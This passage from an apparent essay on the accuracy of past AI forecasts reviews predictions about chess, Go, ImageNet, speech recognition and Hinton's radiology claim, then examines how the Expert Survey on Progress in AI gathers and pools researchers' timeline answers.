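| Thompson | About 1980 | 2011 | 14 years too late |
| Levy, from a graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Levy, as he recalls it | 1980s | 1997 | None |
| 43 experts, median | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
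| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years too late |

Even in chess, the accuracy of a forecast can depend on what counts as defeat. One participant in the 1993 discussion asked whether "defeat" meant one game or a whole match, and guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 and the match a year later, so the first guess was exactly right and the second was 23 years too late. A player can also win a match without being the stronger one. After Kasparov's defeat, Levy (1997) weighed the evidence and concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four.

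### Go

After Deep Blue's win at chess, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a New York Times reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". In a 2016 article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the reporter described this as the prevailing wisdom of the time. By then, Hut said, "I was way off, clearly".

The pessimists had good reasons. Chess programs won by searching a tree of moves and replies and scoring the positions at the end of each branch. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 article by three computer Go researchers, explains why this worked so badly in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves per turn and a game lasts around 50 moves, while a Go player can have more than 250 options and a game lasts about 350 moves. Scoring a position is also harder in Go. A chess program can add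 up the value of the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on all the others. Levy, who repeatedly predicted that computers wouldn't master Go until about 2035, noted that strong players often couldn't explain why one position was better than another. He thought programmers could hardly build in knowledge that experts couldn't explain to them.

He missed that a program could learn to judge positions without anyone explaining them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from millions of moves in human games and then from games against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

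| Forecaster | Made in | Year given for Go | Error against 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Levy | After 1994 | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, from a trend | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | By 2020 at the latest | Correct |

Coulom thought a win was about ten years off, even though he had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. Jonathan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, had thought around 2004 that a computer would not beat the Go masters in his lifetime, but by 2014 he found it plausible that one would do so soon.

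As in chess, the size of each forecast's error depends on which match is used. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That date makes Yamashita's forecast two years too early and Coulom's seven years too late. It doubles Yamashita's error but barely changes Hut's.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, a panel moderator asked the audience for a show of hands on when computers would master Go, starting at about 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. At the end only one man still had his hand up, for less than ten years, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and three months later.

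The organisers expected about 33 Turing Award winners at the event, but nobody recorded which of them were in the room, which of them voted or what they voted for. Many people in the audience don't appear to have raised a hand at all. The popular claim that none of 33 Turing Award winners foresaw what was about to happen therefore overstates what the poll measured.

The question was also ambiguous. "Ninety years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now", and the pattern of raised hands suggests that people read it both ways. A fair number of hands were up at ten years. Someone who expected a win within the decade could have raised a hand then and lowered it when the moderator asked about less than ten years, taking that to mean much sooner. Starting from the highest number may also have made the answers higher.

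Just before the vote, Thompson told the story of the chess championship around 1980, where he had been the only person in the room who wasn't wildly optimistic. He was pessimistic about Go too. So the audience had just heard a respected colleague warn them about people who name early dates. They still look too pessimistic as a group, but a show of hands is poor evidence of what they would have written down privately.

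### One stone a year

Anyone at the centenary could have made a decent forecast with a single division. In Go, a weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and one stone roughly makes up for one amateur rank. The best programs had been improving by about one stone a year for decades. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists the ranks of a leading program, Zen19, on an online server: 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. Slightly less than five stones separated a 5-dan player from the best humans. So:

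years remaining = gap ÷ yearly gain = 5 ÷ 1 = 5

That gives 2017. Ranking systems differ, so the gap was uncertain by one or two stones, and the date could fall anywhere from 2015 to 2019. At Zen19's recent pace of four ranks in three years, the wait would be less than four years. Even if progress had suddenly slowed to half a stone a year, the wait would be only ten years, until 2022. Yamashita did a similar calculation with data up to 2011 and got four years.

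Many people who knew these numbers didn't believe the trend would last. In the 2012 forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, one Go player recalled that a few years earlier "a lot of us" had expected programs to jump into the dan ranks and then stall. That expectation was reasonable. Programs had improved sharply after about 2005 because of one new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random games from it and counting the wins. Progress from a single new idea often runs out, and nobody could say what the next idea would be.

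For a while they seemed to be right. In March 2012 Zen beat a top professional, Takemiya Masaki, with a four-stone handicap. More than two years later, the IEEE Spectrum researchers still cited a four-stone win, this time by Crazy Stone, as the state of the art, and wrote that progress had slowed. A forecaster who put the gap at four stones in 2014 and expected it to shrink by half a stone a year would have predicted parity in 2022, which is close to Coulom's answer. Coulom may simply have relied on the most recent data.

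People may also have overestimated the gap. Grace notes that ratings start at 30 kyu for beginners and that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. Counting up from 30 kyu, a 5-dan program had climbed 34 ranks and had about five to go. Five stones may have sounded like a long way because a strong amateur needs many years to become a champion, if it happens at all.

### Did trends beat opinions?

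Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage argued for forecasting from trends in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Commentators were calling AlphaGo's progress sudden because experts had expected it to take another decade. Brundage replied that nobody had polled the experts rigorously and that the pessimistic quotes were arguably cherry-picked. Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away. The few people who had extrapolated the data, such as Yamashita, weren't far off.

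But the Fan Hui match did surprise some experts. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, a collection of reactions to the match (Conn, 2016), the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi said that the field "did not expect this to happen so soon". Brundage accepts that some experts were surprised, but says this was to be expected because expert opinion about the future of AI has long been unreliable.

Chess allows a fairer comparison of extrapolation with expert opinion, because 43 experts were polled. Levy's graph missed by three years in one direction, and the experts' median forecast missed by three years in the other. Levy drew the graph three years before the poll, which made the forecast harder, but its advantage over the median was still small. It was more accurate than many of the individual experts, including Levy, whose own forecast in 1989 was off by 17 years. There was no such poll for Go, so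 people compare one good extrapolation with the most quotable guesses.

There is also a selection problem, because Brundage looked for extrapolations after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, when a forecast of 2015 was interesting and a failed one would have been forgotten. Nobody kept a list of all the trend lines that people drew for Go, or for the other tasks on which AI researchers once saw steady progress. A proper test would need that list, with the forecasts written down in advance. Without it, the record supports the modest conclusion that when a trend has lasted for decades and the gap is small, a forecaster who expects a much later date should have a specific reason.

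Brundage's article contains one forecast that avoids the problem of selection in hindsight, because it appeared the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee. He plotted AlphaGo's playing strength against the number of graphics chips it used and extended the line to the thinking time it would have in the match. The line reached about Lee's level. He also allowed for DeepMind's other improvements and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", and it won. This is only one success, at very short range.

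The trend in stones also partly reflected how much money and effort people had been putting into Go, so it did not account for the sharp rise in both when DeepMind took an interest. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program, and had a team of 15 to 20 people. A much smaller version, with one graphics chip, would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Levy blamed his failed forecast on not foreseeing that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take on Go.

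Forecasters who extrapolate also need enough time to see a trend. According to summaries by AI Impacts (2020), AI took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess, and more than 30 in both draughts and Go. In the video game StarCraft, it took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. Periods this long give forecasters plenty of data before the machine wins, but Atari games gave them much less. By Brundage's account, programs became roughly as good as people only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score across the games was about six times the human level. If a new ability develops as Atari play did, forecasters may have no useful trend to extrapolate until the transition is nearly over.

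### From games to general ability

Simon and his colleagues cared about when a computer would win at chess because they thought it would reveal how intelligence works in general. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes a history of the field by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who reached the essence of great chess playing "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". The researchers thought a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional, and all the brilliant people who are mediocre at chess.

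The belief meant that a forecast about chess was also a forecast about general capability. It would have been reasonable if the only way to play great chess were to think like a grandmaster. Several researchers tried to build programs that way. Van den Herik writes that the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik wanted to imitate a grandmaster's thinking, and that this produced good ideas about AI but did little to improve play. In a match in 1966 and 1967, a Soviet program that relied on brute force beat a more selective one from Stanford 3–1. By 1981, mclure reports, McCarthy had grown unhappy with computer chess because there was less and less AI in it.

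Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes Deep Blue as a special-purpose machine that evaluated 200 million positions a second and did nothing except play chess. People had supplied its knowledge of the game, and its calculations were of no use for anything else. IBM learned a great deal about searching chess positions from building it, but very little about how a machine might read a letter or plan a holiday.

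Simon and Newell's lecture helps explain why. They distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in exact numerical terms and solve by known methods, from ill-structured ones such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where even the goal is vague. They said most executive decisions are closer to the second kind. In 1957, chess already had exact rules and an exact goal and lacked only a feasible method of calculation, which faster computers and better search later supplied. Search cannot settle what a good sick-leave policy is, so the win at chess was weak evidence about most executive work.

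AlphaGo is a harder case because it learned much of its skill at Go. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a Monte Carlo search used both to look ahead. Hassabis argued that these techniques, unlike Deep Blue's, were general-purpose. Brundage partly agreed, though AlphaGo also used some hand-made features and its designers knew a lot about Go.

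AlphaGo was still a narrow system. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the New York Times that it recognised only patterns on Go boards and could not generalise even to a similar game with different rules. It also needed millions of examples to learn patterns that a person seems to pick up from a few. And it had advantages that are rare outside games. It could play itself as often as computing time allowed, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. A trainee manager, for example, could not practise by running a million companies.

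Later versions overcame part of Mitchell's objection. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. The method therefore worked in more than one game, but each game still required training from scratch, exact rules and a clear result.

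Brundage had already written that AI research had mostly shown "general approaches for building narrow systems" and that progress on those approaches need not mean much progress towards general systems. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the year of AlphaGo's win and learned little about when a machine could do most office jobs.

The New York Times reporter misjudged both how hard Go would be for computers and what a computer's victory would mean. In 1997 he wrote that humans would remain champions for a long time, and that a computer's victory would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016, after Lee lost, he wrote that the second claim no longer seemed so true.

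## Forecasts about image, speech and medical recognition

It is harder to say when AI matches people at recognising what is in a photograph, a recording or a medical scan than when it beats them at a game like Go, where the winner is clear. Someone has to choose the test material, decide which answers count as right and measure how well people do, and each choice can move the date of "human level" by years. There are also fewer dated forecasts than for games. Vision researchers seem to have made almost none, while speech researchers made a good series of them. In medicine, by far the best-known forecast is one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

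### The ImageNet contest

From 2010 to 2017 the main test of image recognition was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a database of over 14 million labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, including more than 120 kinds of dog, and then ran them on 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could name five categories for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning errors of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task.

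The human error rate that people usually compare with these figures, 5.1%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, at about a minute each, using a list of all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures of each. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list.

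Andrej Karpathy, who ran the comparison, says on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". Even a perfect observer would have been marked wrong on some pictures because of how they were labelled. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explains that the organisers searched the internet for, say, "Border Terrier" and asked people only whether each picture showed one. If the picture also showed something else on the list, naming that other thing counted as wrong.

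AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds a baseline for untrained people. Five people tried the task informally, and their median error was 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first below the trained annotator's. This is why AI Impacts puts the gap between untrained and trained human level at about three years. But other baselines give other dates:

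| Human baseline | Human error | First program below it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five untrained testers, median | 19% | AlexNet, 16.4% | 2012 |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | Clarifai, 11.7% | 2013 |
| Annotator with 500 practice images | 5.1% | *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, 4.94% | 2015 |
| Both annotators combined | 2.4% | SENet, 2.25% | 2017 |

The last baseline favors people because it counts an image as correct if either annotator labeled it correctly. It also uses only 204 images, which were somewhat easier than average for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The 2015 result of 4.94% was effectively a tie, because with 1,500 images, chance alone could have put the annotator's error anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%. ResNet, the winning program later that year, had an error of 3.57%, clearly lower than this one annotator's.

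The date of human-level performance on ImageNet also depends on the labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) corrected them and accepted every correct answer for an image. The best human scored 97.4% on this measure. The newest models beat that score, but models in an earlier comparison had not. People were still slightly better at recognising inanimate objects. So a judge could reasonably date human-level performance to 2012, 2022 or several years in between.

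None of these dates shows when machines could see as well as people outside the contest. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* says that its result does not show machine vision beating human vision in general. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), people do about equally well on ImageNet and on a new set of images collected in the same way. Models did substantially worse on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, even after allowing for doubtful labels. In January 2024, AIhub reported that people still outperformed object recognition models in real-world applications.

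There seems to be no poll of vision researchers like the 1989 chess poll. The nearest thing to a forecast came in September 2014, when Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that people would "soon" beat the best models only with a lot of effort, expertise and time. They gave no year but were right about the direction, and a model overtook the trained annotator five months later.

Extending the trend in error rates would have worked well. The winning error had halved about every two years since 2010, so extending the trend in September 2014 gives about nine months until a program matched the human error rate of 5.1%. Doing the same in 2012, from the first three contests, gives early 2017, about two years too late. But nobody could have made the 2012 forecast at the time, because nobody measured the human error rate until 2014, when programs were already close to it. Go forecasters didn't have this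 problem, because they could always see how far programs were from the champions.

### Speech transcription

Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, report on five surveys, conducted every six years from 1997, of speech researchers at a specialist workshop. One question asked when speech recognition would be as accurate as the average human transcriber. The 1997 answers to the survey as a whole were so gloomy that the organisers agreed not to publish them because they worried about the effect on funders. They changed their minds after the second survey.

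In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on standard recordings of telephone conversations. A Stanford index of AI progress also treated parity as reached, according to Veritone, which sells AI software. But matching people on recorded phone calls is weak evidence that a system can do so in a courtroom, in a noisy kitchen or with an unfamiliar accent. In the 2021 round of the workshop survey, the median answer for matching an average transcriber was still 2030, although only 21 people took part.

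The table compares the earlier forecasts with both dates. The 2030 date is itself a forecast, so the last column is provisional.

| Survey | Respondents | Median forecast | Error if parity came in 2016 | Error if it comes in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 4 years too late | 10 years too early |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 14 years too late | None |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19 years too late | 5 years too late |
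| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 14 years too late | None |

The 1997 group did best if the Microsoft result counts and worst if it doesn't. Both columns score the same forecast and differ only in what the judge thinks a phone-call test proves.

Forecasts of when people would use the technology were less accurate. In 1997 the median respondent expected most new PCs to have dictation by 2000 and most automated phone lines to accept speech by 2002. The 2021 respondents put these milestones at 2020 and 2021, about 20 years later than forecast. Those dates are also opinions, but from specialists looking at the recent past.

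### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was obvious that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that "it might be ten years". The New Republic gives the wording as "within five years", and many retellings leave out the ten-year figure. The five-year deadline passed in late 2021 and the ten-year deadline passed in late 2026.

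The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, he recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and that neither objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists.

The prediction still doesn't specify what AI would do better. It could mean matching experts on a chosen set of images, matching them in clinics, or doing the whole job so that hospitals no longer need radiologists, and the evidence differs for each.

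### Reading a chosen set of scans

In 2014, before Hinton spoke, Karpathy had already listed "various medical imaging tasks" among those where models were near or above human level. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) describes a Mayo Clinic model that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans before a tumour is visible. The model caught 73.0% of the cancers, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists caught 38.9%.

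A model can catch more cancers by raising more false alarms. In one outside group, the model correctly cleared 81.3% of people without the disease. If doctors used it on 1,000 people, one of whom had the cancer, it would wrongly flag about 187 people and have a 73% chance of catching the one case. False alarms were a smaller problem in the main test set because 63 of its 493 patients had cancer.

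General-purpose AI did much worse on a broader set of difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 such cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Newer models may well do better, but whether they beat humans will also depend on which humans they are compared with. An AI that scored 60% would beat the trainees easily and still be far behind the radiologists.

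How well specialised tools perform also depends on which doctor they are compared with. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says that AI reads emergency chest and bone X-rays about as well as an ordinary radiologist or an emergency doctor, but less well than a radiologist who specialises in them. So the first claim is true for a growing number of findings, and was partly true by 2016, but the evidence doesn't support it for radiology as a whole.

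### Working in clinics

The best evidence that AI helps in practice comes from breast screening in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A study of more than 460,000 women between July 2021 and February 2023 compared standard double reading with readings supported by AI from Vara, a Berlin company. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?* reports that with AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that radiologists also detected more brain aneurysms when they used an AI tool.

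These results are for radiologists using AI, whereas Hinton forecast that AI would do better than radiologists. There is much less evidence on AI working alone. In September 2026 Vara received the first European certification for AI that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the company's main study tested a different way of using the system. The certificate covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must still read each mammogram that the AI does not report as clearly normal. In the German study the AI classed 59.4% of mammograms as normal, so radiologists might still have to read about 40%.

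A good test result may not carry over to a new clinic. The imaging company SimonMed (2026) took a model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays and their reports, and trained it further on over 150,000 exams from its own patients. The share of lung nodules the model caught rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest increase in false alarms. Testing only the retrained model would therefore have overstated how well the original performed. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, also says in a company announcement that results may not carry over. According to the announcement, Vara's safety system returns a site to full human reading if performance signals drift outside set limits.

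AI tools are now common in radiology. In early 2026, about three quarters of the 1,400 medical AI devices authorised in the United States were for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. This count covers devices that companies can sell and doesn't measure how much doctors use them. Some newer systems draft full reports for radiologists to check. In a November 2026 announcement, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, Mosaic Clinical Technologies said that its drafts had serious errors no more often than radiologists' original reports, and that radiologists using the models worked 27% faster on CT scans.

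The claim about clinics has partly come true. AI was proving useful as an assistant around Hinton's first deadline, and it was allowed to work alone on the easiest mammograms just before his second.

### Replacing radiologists

Hospitals have not replaced their radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* cites the economist Christoph Herpfer's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, 7,469 job advertisements were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

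Herpfer explains that reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures, so they can spend the time AI saves on other work. Demand for scans also matters. If AI let every radiologist read 27% more scans while demand rose by 40%, hospitals would still need 10% more radiologists. Palazón says AI currently creates more work than it saves, because doctors have to follow up its false alarms.

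The law also protects radiologists' jobs. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a cancer. Employment figures therefore can't show how well AI reads scans, since hospitals would need a physician even if the AI were better. They do show that following the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have made the present shortage worse.

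Hinton accepted much of this in May 2025. He told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists more efficient and accurate. His answer is more candid than Simon's about chess. But restricting the forecast to image analysis nine years later also makes it easier to defend, and his advice to stop training radiologists only made sense if image analysis was most of their job.

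### Scoring forecasts without a winner

Hinton gave no probability, but suppose "completely obvious" meant 95% for the five-year deadline. His forecast could count as correct if AI only had to beat radiologists on some chosen sets of images, which would give it a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025. If AI had to read scans better than radiologists in general, the forecast would be wrong and score 0.90, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The second reading is closer to what Hinton said, but he didn't specify a test for judging the forecast.

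The date of the computer's victory in Go changes by less than two years depending on which match is counted. The date of human-level performance on ImageNet can change by ten years with a different baseline or set of labels, and for speech the two dates are already 14 years apart.

A judge's standards for deciding whether a milestone has been met affect all forecasts in the same direction, so collecting more forecasts doesn't remove the bias. A strict judge will find that most milestones arrived late or haven't arrived, which makes forecasters look too optimistic. The same forecasters may look well calibrated or too cautious to a lenient judge. A calibration score for recognition forecasts therefore depends partly on the judge's standards, unless the forecasters agreed beforehand on the test images or recordings, the people to compare with and the score needed to win.

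## Surveys of AI researchers and experiments on question wording

Surveys avoid one weakness of the forecasts about chess, Go and radiology, because everyone answers the same written question and gives probabilities. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. To test the effect of wording, the organisers randomly assign respondents to different versions of what looks like the same question, and the answers differ by decades.

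### The four rounds

In each round, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal. This doesn't seem to have affected the results, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

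The table shows the years by which the pooled forecasts give a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task (HLMI) and at every occupation (FAOL).

| Round | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

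The organisers put the FAOL question to a smaller share of respondents, and only 97 people answered it in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The change in the forecast date from 2138 to 2164 may therefore be mostly due to chance.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and removed nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the group's 2023 round was larger. The delay matters more than the size because readers who saw the 2042 date in late 2026 could easily take it for a current view, when it is what researchers thought at the end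 of 2024.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the first round. The pooled forecast of about 300 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060. This looks close to the ESPAI dates on either side of it, but AI Impacts points out that much of the data is not directly comparable because Zhang's team changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

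In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed about 300 specialists in AI and robotics and about 550 readers of an online article about AI. He asked when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical human, the less demanding standard from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The specialists' median dates for a 50% chance fell in the first half of the 2060s, later than the readers' median of around 2040. The readers had chosen to read about AI and to answer the survey, so they aren't a representative sample of the public.

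Walsh's specialists also gave about the same year as the 2016 ESPAI respondents, although the ESPAI milestone was much harder to reach. This is weak evidence because different people answered the two surveys, but it suggests that researchers don't adjust their dates much when the definition is more demanding.

### Who answers

When 80% to 90% of the people invited don't reply, the results could reflect who chooses to answer. Grace defends the survey's methods in *FAQ* and says the response rate is normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, which also suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. But a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who reply expect something different from those who don't.

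The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from influencing whether they responded. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that they first tested the payment on two random groups of 1,003 people, and the group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate.

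Roughly 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, after seeing at most the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, about 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a given question answered it.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. These imbalances affect the forecast only if the groups expect different dates. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, but those with a first degree from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest.

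Too few replies from Asia would therefore make the published date slightly too late. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia and they responded at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 42% of respondents. Correcting for the missing eight percentage points would move the date earlier by about 0.08 × 11, or roughly one year.

Public records can't show whether people didn't reply because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that this might explain 10% of the non-replies, though she doubts the share is that high. In 2023, 85% of those invited didn't reply, so 10% of the non-replies would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them expected HLMI later than the median respondent did, the true median would move only to about the 55th percentile of the responses.

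The organisers also checked how much thought respondents had given to when HLMI would arrive. Only 7.6% said "a great deal", so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But this also means that most of the forecasts come from people who had never made a special study of the question, and who answered it along with many other questions in a quarter of an hour.

The invitation list has a more serious gap. Portfolio reports that frontier AI companies have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, and that the organisers think these companies' researchers are probably under-represented. Payments and reminders can't fix this because they only reach people who were invited. The missing researchers see models that others don't, so they probably know more about the next year or two of progress. But they also work for firms that profit when people believe AGI is near, so including them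 would add a different bias.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts build the published curve from these answers, and no respondent sees it.

Before comparing question wordings, the analysts cleaned the data from the 2023 survey. Some people had entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, so the analysts converted it. They recorded the few answers of "never" as 100 million years. They also dropped sets of answers in which the chance that something had already happened fell over time, which is impossible. 196 people, or 7% of all respondents, had given at least one such set.

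Next, the analysts fit a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, with one number that sets the shape and another that stretches the curve over more or fewer years. For each person, they choose the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is the probability the person gave for year tᵢ, and F(tᵢ) is the probability on the fitted curve.

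In 2023, respondents who were asked for years rather than probabilities gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years approximates these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

But a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that the curves fit more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of it not happening by then from 10% to 0.02%.

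The rule for choosing the curve causes this. Squared error counts a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad everywhere, though moving from 90% to nearly 100% changes a belief far more than moving from 50% to 60%. When the gamma curve can't match all three points, it tends to match two and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski prefers to minimise the log loss:

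−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))]

This becomes very large when the curve assigns a probability near 100% to something that the respondent doubted. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change affected the pooled forecast much. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but most of the original fits were acceptable, so the bad ones may be too few to matter.

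Analysts need complete curves to put all the answers on one scale, because half of the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities. For a single question, reporting the raw answers may be better. The organisers also ask about the next 40 years for HLMI but the next 50 for FAOL, because of a mistake in 2016 that they kept for consistency.

In the last step the analysts average the curves. For each year t, they take the mean of everyone's probabilities:

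A(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fⱼ(t)

N is the number of respondents and Fⱼ is the curve of respondent j. The published date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for HLMI.

### Mean, median and a date of 2073

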